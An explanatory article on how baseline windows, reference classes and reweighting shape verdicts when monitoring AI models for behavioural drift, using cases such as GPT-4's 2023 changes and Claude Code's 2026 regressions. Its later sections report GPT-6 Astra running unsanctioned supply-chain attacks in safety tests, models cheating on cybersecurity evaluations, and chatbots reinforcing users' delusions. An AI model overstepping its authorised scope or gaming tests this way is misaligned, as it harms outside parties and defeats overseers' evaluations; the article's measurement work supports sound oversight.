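# Choosing baseline windows for detecting anomalous model behaviour

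## What is a baseline window, and why can it change the verdict?

A *baseline window* is the past period that an evaluator uses to define normal behaviour for an AI model. The evaluator may be the model's developer, an outside auditor or a company that has built a product on the model. They use records from that period to work out how the model should be expected to behave, then compare this with its behaviour in a later period, the *recent window*. If the two differ too much, the evaluator calls the recent behaviour anomalous and looks for a reason.

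Such comparisons matter because a model that passed its safety tests at release may behave differently a month later. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, lists some routine causes: providers update models under unchanged names, businesses fine-tune them (train them further on specialised material), and training pipelines feed a model's own filtered outputs back into it. Changes to the software around a model can also affect its behaviour. In March and April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made three changes to its coding tool Claude Code that worsened the results for some users. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, another contained a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, and the third told the model to write less. The changes affected different users on different dates. According to Anthropic's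 *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company began investigating complaints in early March but at first had trouble distinguishing them from normal variation in user feedback. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the same difficulty with an earlier set of bugs that had also made Claude's results worse.

### The quantities compared

The usual measure is the *failure rate*, the share of runs in which the model fails. A run is one attempt at one task. The evaluator defines what counts as a failure, which might be a wrong answer, a deleted file or compliance with a dangerous request.

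A failure rate needs dates. The epidemiology textbook chapter *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects* gives the example of a newspaper claim that women aged 60 have a 2% risk of dying from cardiovascular disease. Readers can't interpret the claim without a time period, because 2% is far too high for the next week and probably too low for the rest of a lifetime. Similarly, "fails in 0.4% of runs" is incomplete until the evaluator says which runs it covers and when they took place.

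The runs must also be comparable. A *reference class* is the set of cases used for comparison, here runs alike in model version, tasks, tools, settings and grader (the person or program that marks each run as a success or a failure). Even a setting that seems minor can greatly affect the results. Kaplan fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, the model's answers barely changed until the harmful share of the training data reached 90%, but with reasoning off, they shifted steadily as that share grew. An evaluator who took the baseline with reasoning on and the recent window with it off could mistake the effect of that setting for a change in the model.

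Many evaluators also leave a *gap* between the two windows, so that the start of an anomaly doesn't immediately become part of the baseline. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) developed the Early Aberration Reporting System to spot disease outbreaks in daily patient counts. One version uses the previous seven days as its baseline. Zhu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Initial Evaluation of the Early Aberration Reporting System* that a day that sets off a signal then joins the next day's baseline, which raises the expected level and makes a second signal less likely. Another version uses seven days from further back, which keeps the start of an outbreak out of the baseline for the days right after it. A slowly developing fault in a model could also enter its own baseline and become harder to detect.

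### Ordinary variation and change with a cause

No process repeats itself exactly. Shewhart (1931) illustrates this with handwriting in *Economic Control of Quality of Manufactured Product*. If someone pencils the letter *a* several times, trying to make each one the same, the letters still differ because the paper is not smooth, the lead is not uniform, and many other small influences are at work. But they differ only within a certain range, and one person's letters can still be told apart from another's.

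Shewhart, who worked at Bell Telephone Laboratories, called unknown influences of this sort *chance causes*. When they form a stable system, an engineer can use past experience to predict, within limits, how the results will vary. Shewhart called such a process "controlled". He called causes outside the stable system *assignable*, because an engineer can hope to find and remove them. Later writers call the two kinds common and special causes. Mohammed, in a modern introduction to Shewhart's method, stresses that they need different remedies, because reducing common-cause variation requires changing the process itself, while reducing special-cause variation requires identifying the outside cause.

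Shewhart's own data show how hard it is to tell the two apart by eye. In a year of inspections of two types of apparatus, the defective share of type A reached 3.0% in May and 2.8% in October, and that of type B reached 3.0% in February and 2.8% in November. Yet Shewhart's limits flagged both of type A's peaks and neither of type B's. Inspectors had examined roughly 500 pieces of type A in each of its peak months but only about 100 of type B, so each of type B's peaks consisted of three defective pieces.

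He thought that mathematics alone could not determine where to set the limits, and that they had to be justified by working in practice. He offered some evidence that they did. For about thirty items of telephone equipment, engineers traced the causes of results outside the limits, and the average defective share fell from 1.4% in 1923–24 to 0.8% by 1926. He conceded that this evidence was one-sided, because it suggested that results outside the limits have causes worth looking for but did not show whether results inside them do too.

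A language model can give different outputs each time it runs the same prompt. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) attributes this to random sampling (the model picks its words partly by chance) and to the infrastructure that serves the model. Kaplan cites a comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 versions by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, in which repeat runs of the same version gave different answers 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. If another AI model grades the outputs, its mistakes add more noise. To judge a reported rise in misalignment from 0.4% to 0.9%, Kaplan therefore uses a *null test*, which compares two samples from an unchanged model to see how far apart they are.

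### False alarms and detection delay

Since an unchanged model's behaviour also fluctuates, any threshold for signalling a change will sometimes lead to errors or delays. A *false alarm* is a signal when the underlying behaviour has not changed. *Detection delay* is the time between a real change and its signal. An evaluator wants to keep both low, but according to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), raising a given method's threshold reduces false alarms and lengthens the delay, while lowering it does the reverse. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls finding a compromise between them the essence of the problem.

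Shewhart-type charts conventionally place their limits three *standard deviations* (a measure of how widely results scatter) from the expected value. Maghsoodloo of Auburn University calculates that if the results follow the bell-shaped normal distribution, such limits produce about 27 false alarms per 10,000 samples, or roughly one in 370. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines the *average run length* to false alarm as the expected number of observations before an alarm when nothing has changed. Here it is about 370 samples, or about thirty years for one measure checked monthly. An evaluator who checks a hundred unrelated measures monthly should expect a false alarm about every four months.

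### One December, three verdicts

In this invented example, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with software tools) makes 10,000 runs a month on the same kinds of task, with the same grader throughout. It fails 20 times a month from January to April, 30 times a month from May to August, 40 times a month from September to November, and 46 times in December. Real counts would vary more, but these stay level to make the arithmetic easy to follow. Is December abnormal?

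The answer requires an expected count and a standard deviation. For rare failures that occur independently of one another, the standard deviation is close to the square root of the expected count. Iowa State University's *IE 361 Module 30* (2015) builds its control limits this way, at the expected count plus or minus three times its square root. If λ is the expected monthly count and *x* the observed one, the distance between them in standard deviations is

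(*x* − λ) / √λ.

If the evaluator uses January to April as the baseline window, λ is 20, its square root is 4.47, and December is (46 − 20) / 4.47 = 5.8 standard deviations above normal. The agent failed 320 times from January to November, so with those eleven months as the baseline, λ is 29.1, its square root is 5.39, and December is 3.1 standard deviations above normal. With September to November as the baseline, λ is 40, its square root is 6.32, and December is only 0.95 standard deviations above normal.

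| Baseline window | Expected failures | Upper limit (three standard deviations) | December's distance from normal | Verdict on December | Question answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–April | 20 | 33.4 | 5.8 | Clearly anomalous | Is the agent worse than at launch? |
| January–November | 29.1 | 45.3 | 3.1 | Just anomalous | Is it worse than over this year? |
| September–November | 40 | 59.0 | 0.95 | Normal | Is it worse than lately? |

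Every row uses the same December data and the same formula. The verdicts do not contradict one another, because each compares December with a different period. The agent fails more than twice as often as it did at launch, but the December data give little reason to think it has become worse since the autumn. A team deciding whether the release tests still describe the agent needs the comparison with launch. An engineer who wants to know whether last week's software update broke something would do better with the comparison with September to November.

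The middle verdict is fragile, because one fewer failure in December would have put the count inside the limit. The eleven months also mix three different levels, so they do not behave like a single stable system in Shewhart's sense, and the square root of the average understates how much they varied. The standard deviation of the eleven monthly counts is about 8, which would put December only about two standard deviations above the average. All three calculations also treat the expected count as exactly known, although it is only an estimate from a handful of months.

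If something really changed in May in this example, the January–April limit of 33.4 would detect it four months late. The 30 failures in May are below the limit, as are the counts for the next three months, so the first signal comes in September. A limit at two standard deviations, or 28.9 failures, would have caught the change in May, but for normally distributed results such limits give a false alarm about once in 22 checks, compared with once in 370 at three. An evaluator who compared each new level only with the one before it would have had no signal, even though the failure rate rose from 0.20% to 0.46%. May was 2.2 standard deviations above January to April, September was 1.8 above May to August, and December was 0.95 above September to November.

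### Unusual is not the same as bad

A comparison with the past measures how unusual the present is, not whether it is acceptable. Public health defines the two separately. CDC's *Introduction to Epidemiology* defines the baseline level of a disease as the level usually observed in a community, which is "not necessarily the desired level", since the desired level may be zero. It defines an epidemic as a rise above the number of cases normally expected in that place. One of the book's exercises describes a region that usually reports about 60 cases of gonorrhoea a week, and a neighbourhood that usually has at most one case a year of legionellosis, a bacterial lung infection, but had 22 within three weeks. By CDC's definitions, the 22 cases are an epidemic and the 60 are the baseline, even though the 60 are also harmful.

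An AI model can fail just as steadily. If the invented agent went on failing 40 times a month for years, every month would look normal against a baseline drawn from those years, even if each failure destroyed a customer's files. NHS Education for Scotland's *Understanding variation* describes such a process as stable "but not capable", and says that only a fundamental change will improve it. It adds that special causes are not always bad. A month with 5 failures instead of 20 would be highly unusual, and the evaluator should want to know whether the agent had improved or the grader had stopped catching its mistakes. To judge whether a level of failure is acceptable, an evaluator needs a standard from outside the record, because what a model typically does can differ from what it ought to do.

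### The choices behind a verdict

Practical guidance often covers this only briefly. AWS's *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, advice from Amazon's cloud-computing business, tells operators to collect initial production data over a "representative time period", then watch for significant deviations. Each of the three windows in the example could be considered representative of something.

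An evaluator who reports that December was anomalous has made several decisions. One is which runs to count, since a change in the tasks or the grader can change the failure rate even if the model stays the same. Another is how much data the baseline needs before its average is reliable. The evaluator must also decide whether the baseline stays fixed, as January to April does, or moves forward over time, and when to replace it with a new one, for instance after a known update. Finally, the evaluator must decide how far a result can be from the baseline average before it counts as anomalous. Measured against January to November, December is anomalous if the limit is three standard deviations but normal if it is three and a half.

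## What do evaluators compare a model with today?

Evaluators usually compare a model with a dated earlier version, with the model it replaces, or with stored records of its own runs. They seldom justify the period they use, and often they use whatever data is available.

### Two versions from 2023

By the summer of 2023, many users of OpenAI's GPT-4 were convinced that it was getting worse. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) then seemed to confirm this. It compared the March 2023 and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same questions. Chen, Zaharia and Zou chose those versions because they were the two major ones then available through OpenAI's API, which other software uses to send requests to a model.

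In one test, the models had to say whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. The prompt told the models to reason step by step. GPT-4 did so in March, in answers that averaged 638 characters, but its June answers averaged four characters and almost always meant "composite", which was correct for half the numbers.

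The first version of the paper had used only primes, which made the change look even worse. In the AI as Normal Technology essay *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that testing only primes could not measure mathematical ability. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so a test on primes alone would show a collapse and one on composites alone a great improvement. They argued that GPT-4's behaviour had changed, but that the paper did not show it had lost an ability. A model acquires its abilities in pre-training, which is too expensive to repeat. The fine-tuning that developers do regularly is much cheaper and affects which of those abilities the model displays.

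Chen and colleagues later added composites, and the fall from 84.0% to 51.1% comes from that revised test. They drew the composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, where more than four in five are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with factors below 30, so that a model could not succeed by checking only the last digit. The March version could therefore have recognised most of Chen and colleagues' composites but misclassified Narayanan and Kapoor's, which probably explains much of the disagreement.

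The programming results depend just as much on what counts as a failure. On 50 easy problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran and passed the tests as submitted fell from 52% for the March version to 10% for the June version. The June version had put formatting marks around its code, which stopped it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that was not code, the June version passed on 70% of the problems and the March version still on 52%. A programmer who copies the code by hand would therefore prefer the June version, but it would break a company's product if the software ran the output automatically.

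An average can also hide changes that cancel out. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 86.6% to 82.4% in the June version, but 12.2% of its answers changed because that version corrected some old mistakes and made new ones.

At least one of the changes was clearly larger than noise. GPT-3.5 gave a different answer to 27% of opinion-survey questions in June, whereas at most 7% of answers changed between repeat runs of the same version. But Zou said in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was improving or deteriorating.

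Comparing results from only two dates also doesn't show what happened between them. For *ChatLog* (2023), Tu and colleagues tracked ChatGPT's results month by month. On a test of recognising emotions in text, its F1 score (a measure that penalises both wrong answers and missed ones) rose from 24.90% in June to 28.88% in July, then was back at 25.10% in September. An evaluator with only the June and September results would have seen almost no change. On a reading-comprehension test, the score dropped from 58.07% in March to 48.20% in April. The largest changes came between March and April and between June and July, and Tu and colleagues thought these jumps might reflect new versions. Comparing March with June would detect the first change but not show when it happened, and would miss the second.

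### One name, two dates

Chen and colleagues knew they were testing different versions, but Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a large change under a single API name. They used SpiralBench, a test in which one AI model plays a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas and talks to a chatbot for 20 turns. Another model grades each of the chatbot's replies for harmful behaviour, such as flattery or reinforcing a delusion, and for helpful behaviour, such as disagreeing or referring the user to outside help.

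SpiralBench's creator published results for ChatGPT-5 in mid-August 2025, shortly after the model's launch. Kirgis and colleagues ran their own tests in early October and compared the two sets of results on the same 14 opening prompts. In August, ChatGPT-5 showed roughly ten times as much harmful behaviour as helpful behaviour. In October, it showed roughly ten times as much helpful behaviour as harmful. Both tests used the same API name, gpt-5-chat-latest.

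ChatGPT-4o, an older model, showed roughly the same levels of harmful and helpful behaviour from August to October, which makes it less likely that the test itself had changed. If the grader had become more lenient or the simulated user less provocative, ChatGPT-4o's scores would probably have moved too. The evidence is still thin, with only 14 conversations per model at each date. Kaplan observes that none of this study, *ChatLog* and the work of Chen and colleagues states how small a change it could have detected. Noise is unlikely to explain a reversal this large, but it could explain a shift of a few percentage points.

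The two-month interval is the gap between an existing set of results and those of Kirgis and colleagues, who give no argument for that length. The change could have happened at any point in between, all at once or gradually. In the October tests, ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour was also nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat interface that ordinary users see. An evaluator who compared later results from the chat interface with an API baseline could mistake that difference for an improvement over time.

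Without the August results, nobody could have shown that ChatGPT-5 had changed by October. The study's conclusion that safety benchmarking is practically useless if the deployed model can differ the next day is therefore too strong. However, the August results were out of date within two months, and the API name did not indicate the change.

### The preceding model

In a new model's *system card*, a document that reports the results of their tests, developers often compare the model with the previous one. For example, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol is a sensible baseline for customers deciding whether to switch, because they would otherwise keep using it. But how the two models compare depends greatly on the test.

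The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested Astra before its release in a simulated security exercise, with the classifiers that normally block such activity switched off. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of the exercise in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did. AISI said Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than previous OpenAI models.

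OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion about the same two models. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall in alignment evaluations. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* gives some of the counts. In a simulation of 54,218 tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. If both models ran the same number of tasks and the flags were independent, the standard deviation of the difference is about the square root of the total number of flags, or 10.3. The difference of 39 flags is then 3.8 standard deviations, which is unlikely to be due to chance.

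Both findings can be true, because OpenAI's count covers many kinds of misbehaviour across many tasks, few of which led to a serious flag, while AISI's rate covers one kind in a setting where it was a real possibility. Socket notes that even in OpenAI's simulation, Astra was flagged more often than Sol for searching for credentials, although its total was lower. A buyer who wants an assistant for routine work would probably give more weight to OpenAI's result, while one who plans to use the model for security testing would probably give more weight to AISI's. Neither result shows whether Astra's rate is acceptable, because both only compare it with Sol's.

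AISI's comparison applied the same rules to all three models, but their runs differed in practice. Astra often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked, so they never received that reply. The reply cannot be the whole explanation, since Astra still occasionally completed an attack after AISI rewrote the instructions to make the limits explicit. AISI named simulation awareness as the main limitation, because a model may behave differently once it notices signs that its surroundings are not real. If Astra and Sol differ in how often they notice, that could explain part of the gap between their rates.

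The result can also depend on which earlier model the evaluator picks. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that, in AISI's cybersecurity tests, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%. Sol looks slightly worse than GPT-5.5 but slightly better than GPT-5.4. If AISI ran each model about 475 times, the difference between two such rates has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Both gaps are smaller than that, so the figures give little reason to think that Sol differs from either model.

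In a later AISI test, the measured change depended on which earlier model was used as the baseline. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and GPT-5.6 Sol in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate is therefore unchanged from that of its immediate predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, whose perfect score left no room for improvement, but it is up from 0% to 100% when Sol is the baseline. AISI also found that a set-up error had given the two Astra models more access at the start than it intended. The comparison with Sol is still fair if Sol had the same access, even though the test was easier than planned. Otherwise, the error could explain some of the difference.

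Baselines taken from published figures can also be wrong. According to the change log of the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI (2026) corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a set of health questions, on 22 September because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. An evaluator who had used the original figures as a baseline for the next model would have compared that model with incorrect results.

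### Records from production

Records of a model's own use avoid one weakness of these tests because they contain the tasks people actually give the model. Amazon's guidance for operators, mentioned in the previous section, recommends taking the baseline from the start of deployment. Other operators may prefer a rolling baseline, such as the last thirty days. A vendor's recommendation is evidence of what operators do, but it doesn't show how many faults the practice catches.

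Anthropic has described its checks in more detail than most companies have, because those checks missed real faults. According to its account of the 2025 bugs, it normally relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance metrics that year. Engineers also made spot checks and released changes to a small group of users first. After the bugs, the company decided to run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve its customers. Anthropic does not state which past period it compared current results with, or why it chose that period, in either that account or the one from April 2026.

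### The faults of August 2025

On 5 August 2025, Anthropic's systems began sending about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. Two changes on 25 and 26 August introduced further faults. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other sometimes made the software discard the most probable next word. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent more of them to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, this routing fault affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

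Users had been complaining since early August, but Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month, when the complaints became more frequent and persistent. It began releasing fixes on 2 September and corrected the routing on 4 September, thirty days after that fault began. On 12 September, Anthropic announced in its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had found the causes and put mitigations in place for each.

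The arithmetic shows why a company-wide average was a poor detector. If a fault affects a share *s* of runs and raises the failure rate in those runs by *d*, the overall rate rises by

*s* × *d*.

Suppose, for illustration, that requests normally fail 10% of the time and misrouted requests fail 30% of the time. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 10.16%. In the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, it would reach 13.2%, and an average over the whole day or month would be lower. But routing was "sticky", meaning that once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, later ones in the exchange were likely to go there too. Some users could therefore have a failure rate close to 30% while most noticed nothing. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code while the fault was active had at least one message misrouted.

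Anthropic said its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. A test that grades only the final result would count such a run as a success. Anthropic also said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Its privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong, and the three faults produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change, because the change was otherwise standard.

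One of the faults came from an older bug that a workaround had hidden. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable word, and it added a workaround. In August 2025 it removed the workaround, believing it had fixed the underlying problem, and this exposed a deeper bug. The months of normal results before then came from the model running with the workaround, so they did not show how it would behave without it.

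### The disputed spring of 2026

The three changes to Claude Code in March and April 2026, introduced in the previous section, escaped detection for different reasons. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium because long waits were making the program appear frozen. Its tests had already shown slightly lower intelligence at medium effort, with much shorter waits for most tasks, and the company judged the loss acceptable. Users disagreed, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

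On 26 March Anthropic introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. It affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so tests that ran without a break would not have triggered it. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce internally. One suppressed it in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the versions customers used. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, and fixed the bug on 10 April.

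The third change, an instruction to write less, arrived on 16 April together with a new model, Claude Opus 4.7. Comparing results from before and after that date would have mixed the effects of the two. Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without finding any decline. It ran a broader set of evaluations only during the investigation, while removing individual lines of the prompt, a procedure called *ablation*. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Because each model stayed the same while the prompt changed, Anthropic could attribute the drop to the instruction, which it withdrew on 20 April.

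A baseline drawn from recent history can also mislead. The first or second change was in effect on twenty-five of the thirty days before 16 April, so an evaluator who used those thirty days as the baseline would have compared the latest results mostly with a product that was already worse than in February.

In both years, users noticed a problem before the company's evaluations confirmed one. Their baseline was their memory of how Claude used to work, which is unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a common explanation for the 2023 complaints about GPT-4, that people notice more of a chatbot's limitations as they use it more. Complaints can therefore increase while the model stays the same. Anthropic had trouble telling the early reports from ordinary variation in feedback, but did not say in either post-mortem how much feedback usually varies or over what period it had judged this.

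Even after Anthropic's explanation, outside accounts differed on how long the trouble of 2026 had lasted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives six weeks. LeadDev's *How Anthropic's silence fueled a Claude Code trust crisis* (2026) counts seven, and says that Anthropic silently made the product worse while users assumed that the fault was theirs. "Silently" is not quite accurate for the first change, which Anthropic had explained in a message inside the product. The software developer Willison (2026) wrote on 24 April that two months of complaints had turned out to be "grounded in real problems". That would date the first complaints to late February, more than a week before the first of the three changes. Unless he was rounding up, the earliest complaints had some other cause, or none in the software at all.

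## Which runs belong in the baseline?

A baseline requires a choice of which runs to count, as well as which dates to cover. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong records while tidying a hospital's database. That month, 0.3% of all the agent's runs failed, compared with 1% of the runs that used the database tool and 0.1% of the runs for hospitals. The failed run belongs to all three groups, and all three rates can be correct, but they give very different impressions of how surprising the failure was. Philosophers and statisticians call the difficulty of choosing between such groups the *reference class problem*.

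### Narrow classes and uniform classes

The logician John Venn described the problem in *The Logic of Chance* (1866). Every individual thing has an indefinite number of properties, so it belongs to an indefinite number of classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine in ten English people and helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures could be true, but a doctor couldn't use them to decide whether to send an English patient with tuberculosis there.

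In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". Reliability matters as much as narrowness. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, describes a woman who sues over a chemical spill and tries to show that it doubled her risk of cancer. A jury that used everything it knew about her would put her in a class of one, from which no statistics can be compiled.

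Wesley Salmon, another philosopher of science, recommended the broadest *homogeneous* class. A class *C* is homogeneous if no further property *S* changes the rate of failure *F* within it:

P(*F* | *C* and *S*) = P(*F* | *C*) for every permitted *S*.

The properties used to divide runs into classes can't include the outcome itself, because "runs that failed" would then split any class. Salmon wanted the broadest class that no permitted property divides into groups with different rates, because splitting it further would leave less data in each class without changing the rate.

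Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects all the main interpretations of probability, including those that don't define it as a frequency. Someone who defines probability as the tendency of a set-up to produce a result must decide what kind of set-up this is, and someone who defines it as a reasonable degree of belief must decide which statistics the belief should follow. Hájek conceded that some versions of these theories avoid the problem, but thought they did so by giving no useful guidance on what to expect. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) likewise argues that switching from tendencies to degrees of belief does not remove the difficulty.

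Hájek's answer was to treat every probability as conditional. The hospital run then has one probability of failing given that it used the database tool and another given that it was for a hospital, and it has no unconditional one. This removes the apparent contradiction between the rates, but as Hájek admitted, people still have to choose which probability to act on.

### Applying the rules to model runs

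An evaluator can try Reichenbach and Salmon's rules on a log of AI model runs. Suppose the log records three model versions, four system prompts (the operator's standing instructions to the model), five sets of tools, three reasoning settings, two graders and four groups of users. That makes 3 × 4 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 1,440 classes, so 10,000 runs would give about seven per class. The evaluation software in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases, so it would report none for a typical class here. Even 15 runs are far too few to detect rare failures reliably, because a model that fails 0.2% of the time has a 97% chance of completing all 15 without a failure.

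The evaluator must therefore merge some classes. Franklin (2010), in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, accepts Reichenbach's rule with the correction that irrelevant features should not narrow a class. In one of his examples, a US court had to estimate how much heroin Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian smuggler, had carried on seven earlier trips. The court used the average amount found on Nigerian smugglers at the same airport in the same period. Shonubi was also a toll collector, but nobody had reason to think that job affected the amount.

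Most of the features in the log matter when choosing baseline runs for an AI model. System prompts can make answers worse, as the instruction to write less did in Claude Code, and can also set their format. In an experiment by Dickson, cited by Kaplan, nine open models fine-tuned on insecure code gave misaligned answers twice as often when the request specified a structured data format. Tools determine which failures are possible, since an agent without access to files can't delete them. The reasoning setting can mask a shift in behaviour. Even the version label may not be enough to identify the model, since ChatGPT-5 changed greatly under one API name.

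The grader must be the same in both windows, but it can be imperfect. Kaplan argues that a grader's constant biases cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, unless the grader can't detect any of the change.

However, an evaluator should not match runs on every relevant feature, because the suspected cause of a change must be free to differ between the windows. Reichenbach and Salmon wanted the best prediction for a given case, whereas an evaluator looking for anomalies wants to find out whether something has changed the model's behaviour. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort to medium in March 2026, and customers who kept the default got worse results. Comparing medium-effort runs only with earlier medium-effort runs would have hidden this effect. The evaluator should compare runs at each date's default to judge what those customers received, but hold the effort constant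 to judge whether the underlying model had changed.

Salmon's condition is also impossible to verify. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* notes that it covers every possible way of dividing the data, and that nobody can check them all with finite data and computation. An evaluator can check whether Python tasks fail more often than Java tasks, but may not have recorded the property that matters. The requests that Anthropic misrouted in August 2025 would have looked like part of a uniform class to anyone who had not recorded which server handled each one.

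Venn's difficulty also remains when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. If the failed run was the first in which a hospital used the database tool, the evaluator has a failure rate of 1% for the tool, a rate of 0.1% for hospitals and no earlier runs with both. Franklin calls the general problem of combining such rates unsolved. But unlike Venn's doctor, the evaluator can run the agent hundreds of times on hospital tasks with the database tool and count the failures, though these invented tasks may differ from the ones real hospitals set.

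### When the tasks change but the model does not

Users affect the failure rate largely through the tasks they bring. In this invented example, an agent fails 0.1% of its easy tasks and 2% of its hard tasks in both windows, and the only change is that users bring more hard tasks.

| Kind of task | Baseline runs | Baseline failures | Later runs | Later failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.1% fail) | 9,000 | 9 | 7,000 | 7 |
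| Hard (2% fail) | 1,000 | 20 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Total | 10,000 | 29 | 10,000 | 67 |

The total more than doubles, and with 29 as the expected count, 67 is (67 − 29) / √29 = 7.1 standard deviations above normal. An evaluator looking only at the total would conclude that the agent had become much worse, although its failure rate has not risen on either kind of task.

*Reweighting* removes the effect of the task mix. The evaluator takes the recent failure rate *r* for each kind of task, multiplies it by that kind's share *w* of the baseline runs, and adds up the results:

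reweighted failure rate = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + …

Here that gives 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2% = 0.29%, or 29 failures per 10,000 runs, the same as before. Epidemiologists use this method, called direct standardisation, to compare death rates between countries with older and younger populations.

A change in the task mix can also hide a deterioration. Suppose the later window instead has 9,500 easy runs, still failing at 0.1%, and 500 hard runs, now failing at 4%. The expected total is 29.5 failures, almost the same as in the baseline, even though hard tasks fail twice as often. Reweighting to the baseline's task mix gives 9 + 40 = 49 failures, which reveals the deterioration.

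Reweighting works poorly when the recent window contains few runs of one kind. With only 100 hard runs, each failure would count as ten in the reweighted total, so one chance failure could raise the total from 29 to 39. A kind of task absent from the baseline has a weight of zero, so its failures are not counted.

The evaluator also has to sort the tasks without using the agent's own performance. Suppose tasks count as "hard" when the agent needs more than fifty steps to finish them. If an update made the agent clumsier, some easy tasks would take more than fifty steps and move into the hard class. The result could be the table above, with 2,000 more hard tasks and unchanged rates in both classes. Reweighting would then hide the deterioration the evaluator was looking for. The evaluator can avoid this by labelling each task from the user's request before the run starts.

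Output records alone are often not enough to tell which kind of change took place. *How to Distinguish User Behavior and Data Drift in LLMs* (2024), a blog post from WhyLabs, a monitoring software company, describes a clothes shop whose recommendations change because it starts selling to children and teenagers. In other scenarios, the shop renames its clothing categories or someone connects an old version of the model by mistake, and the graphs for these two cases can look identical.

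Even a correct reweighting can hide harm to users. If each failure in the table destroys a customer's files, 67 customers have lost files instead of 29. The reweighted figure fairly measures whether the agent has become worse at a given kind of task, but it leaves out 38 real losses. The operator may have caused them by advertising the agent for work it does badly. An update can also change the task mix by making the model accept difficult requests it used to decline. The extra hard runs are then an effect of the update, and reweighting to the old mix removes that effect. An evaluator should therefore report both the raw and reweighted totals and explain any difference. Which total should trigger action depends on what the evaluator is trying to prevent, and philosophers of medicine disagree about whether such values should influence the choice of reference class.

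### Too narrow or too broad

A narrow class has the right kind of runs but too few of them, while a broad class has plenty of runs but of mixed kinds. *Partial pooling* avoids choosing one or the other by combining the class's own failure rate with the average across classes. If *x* is the class's own rate from *n* runs and μ is the average, the estimate is

μ + *B*(*x* − μ), where *B* = σ_G² / (σ_G² + σ_I²/*n*).

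Here σ_G² is the variance (the square of the standard deviation) of the true rates between classes, and σ_I² is the variance of single results within a class. *B*, the *shrinkage weight*, lies between 0 and 1. As the number of runs in a class grows, *B* rises from near 0 to near 1, and the estimate moves from the average towards the class's own record.

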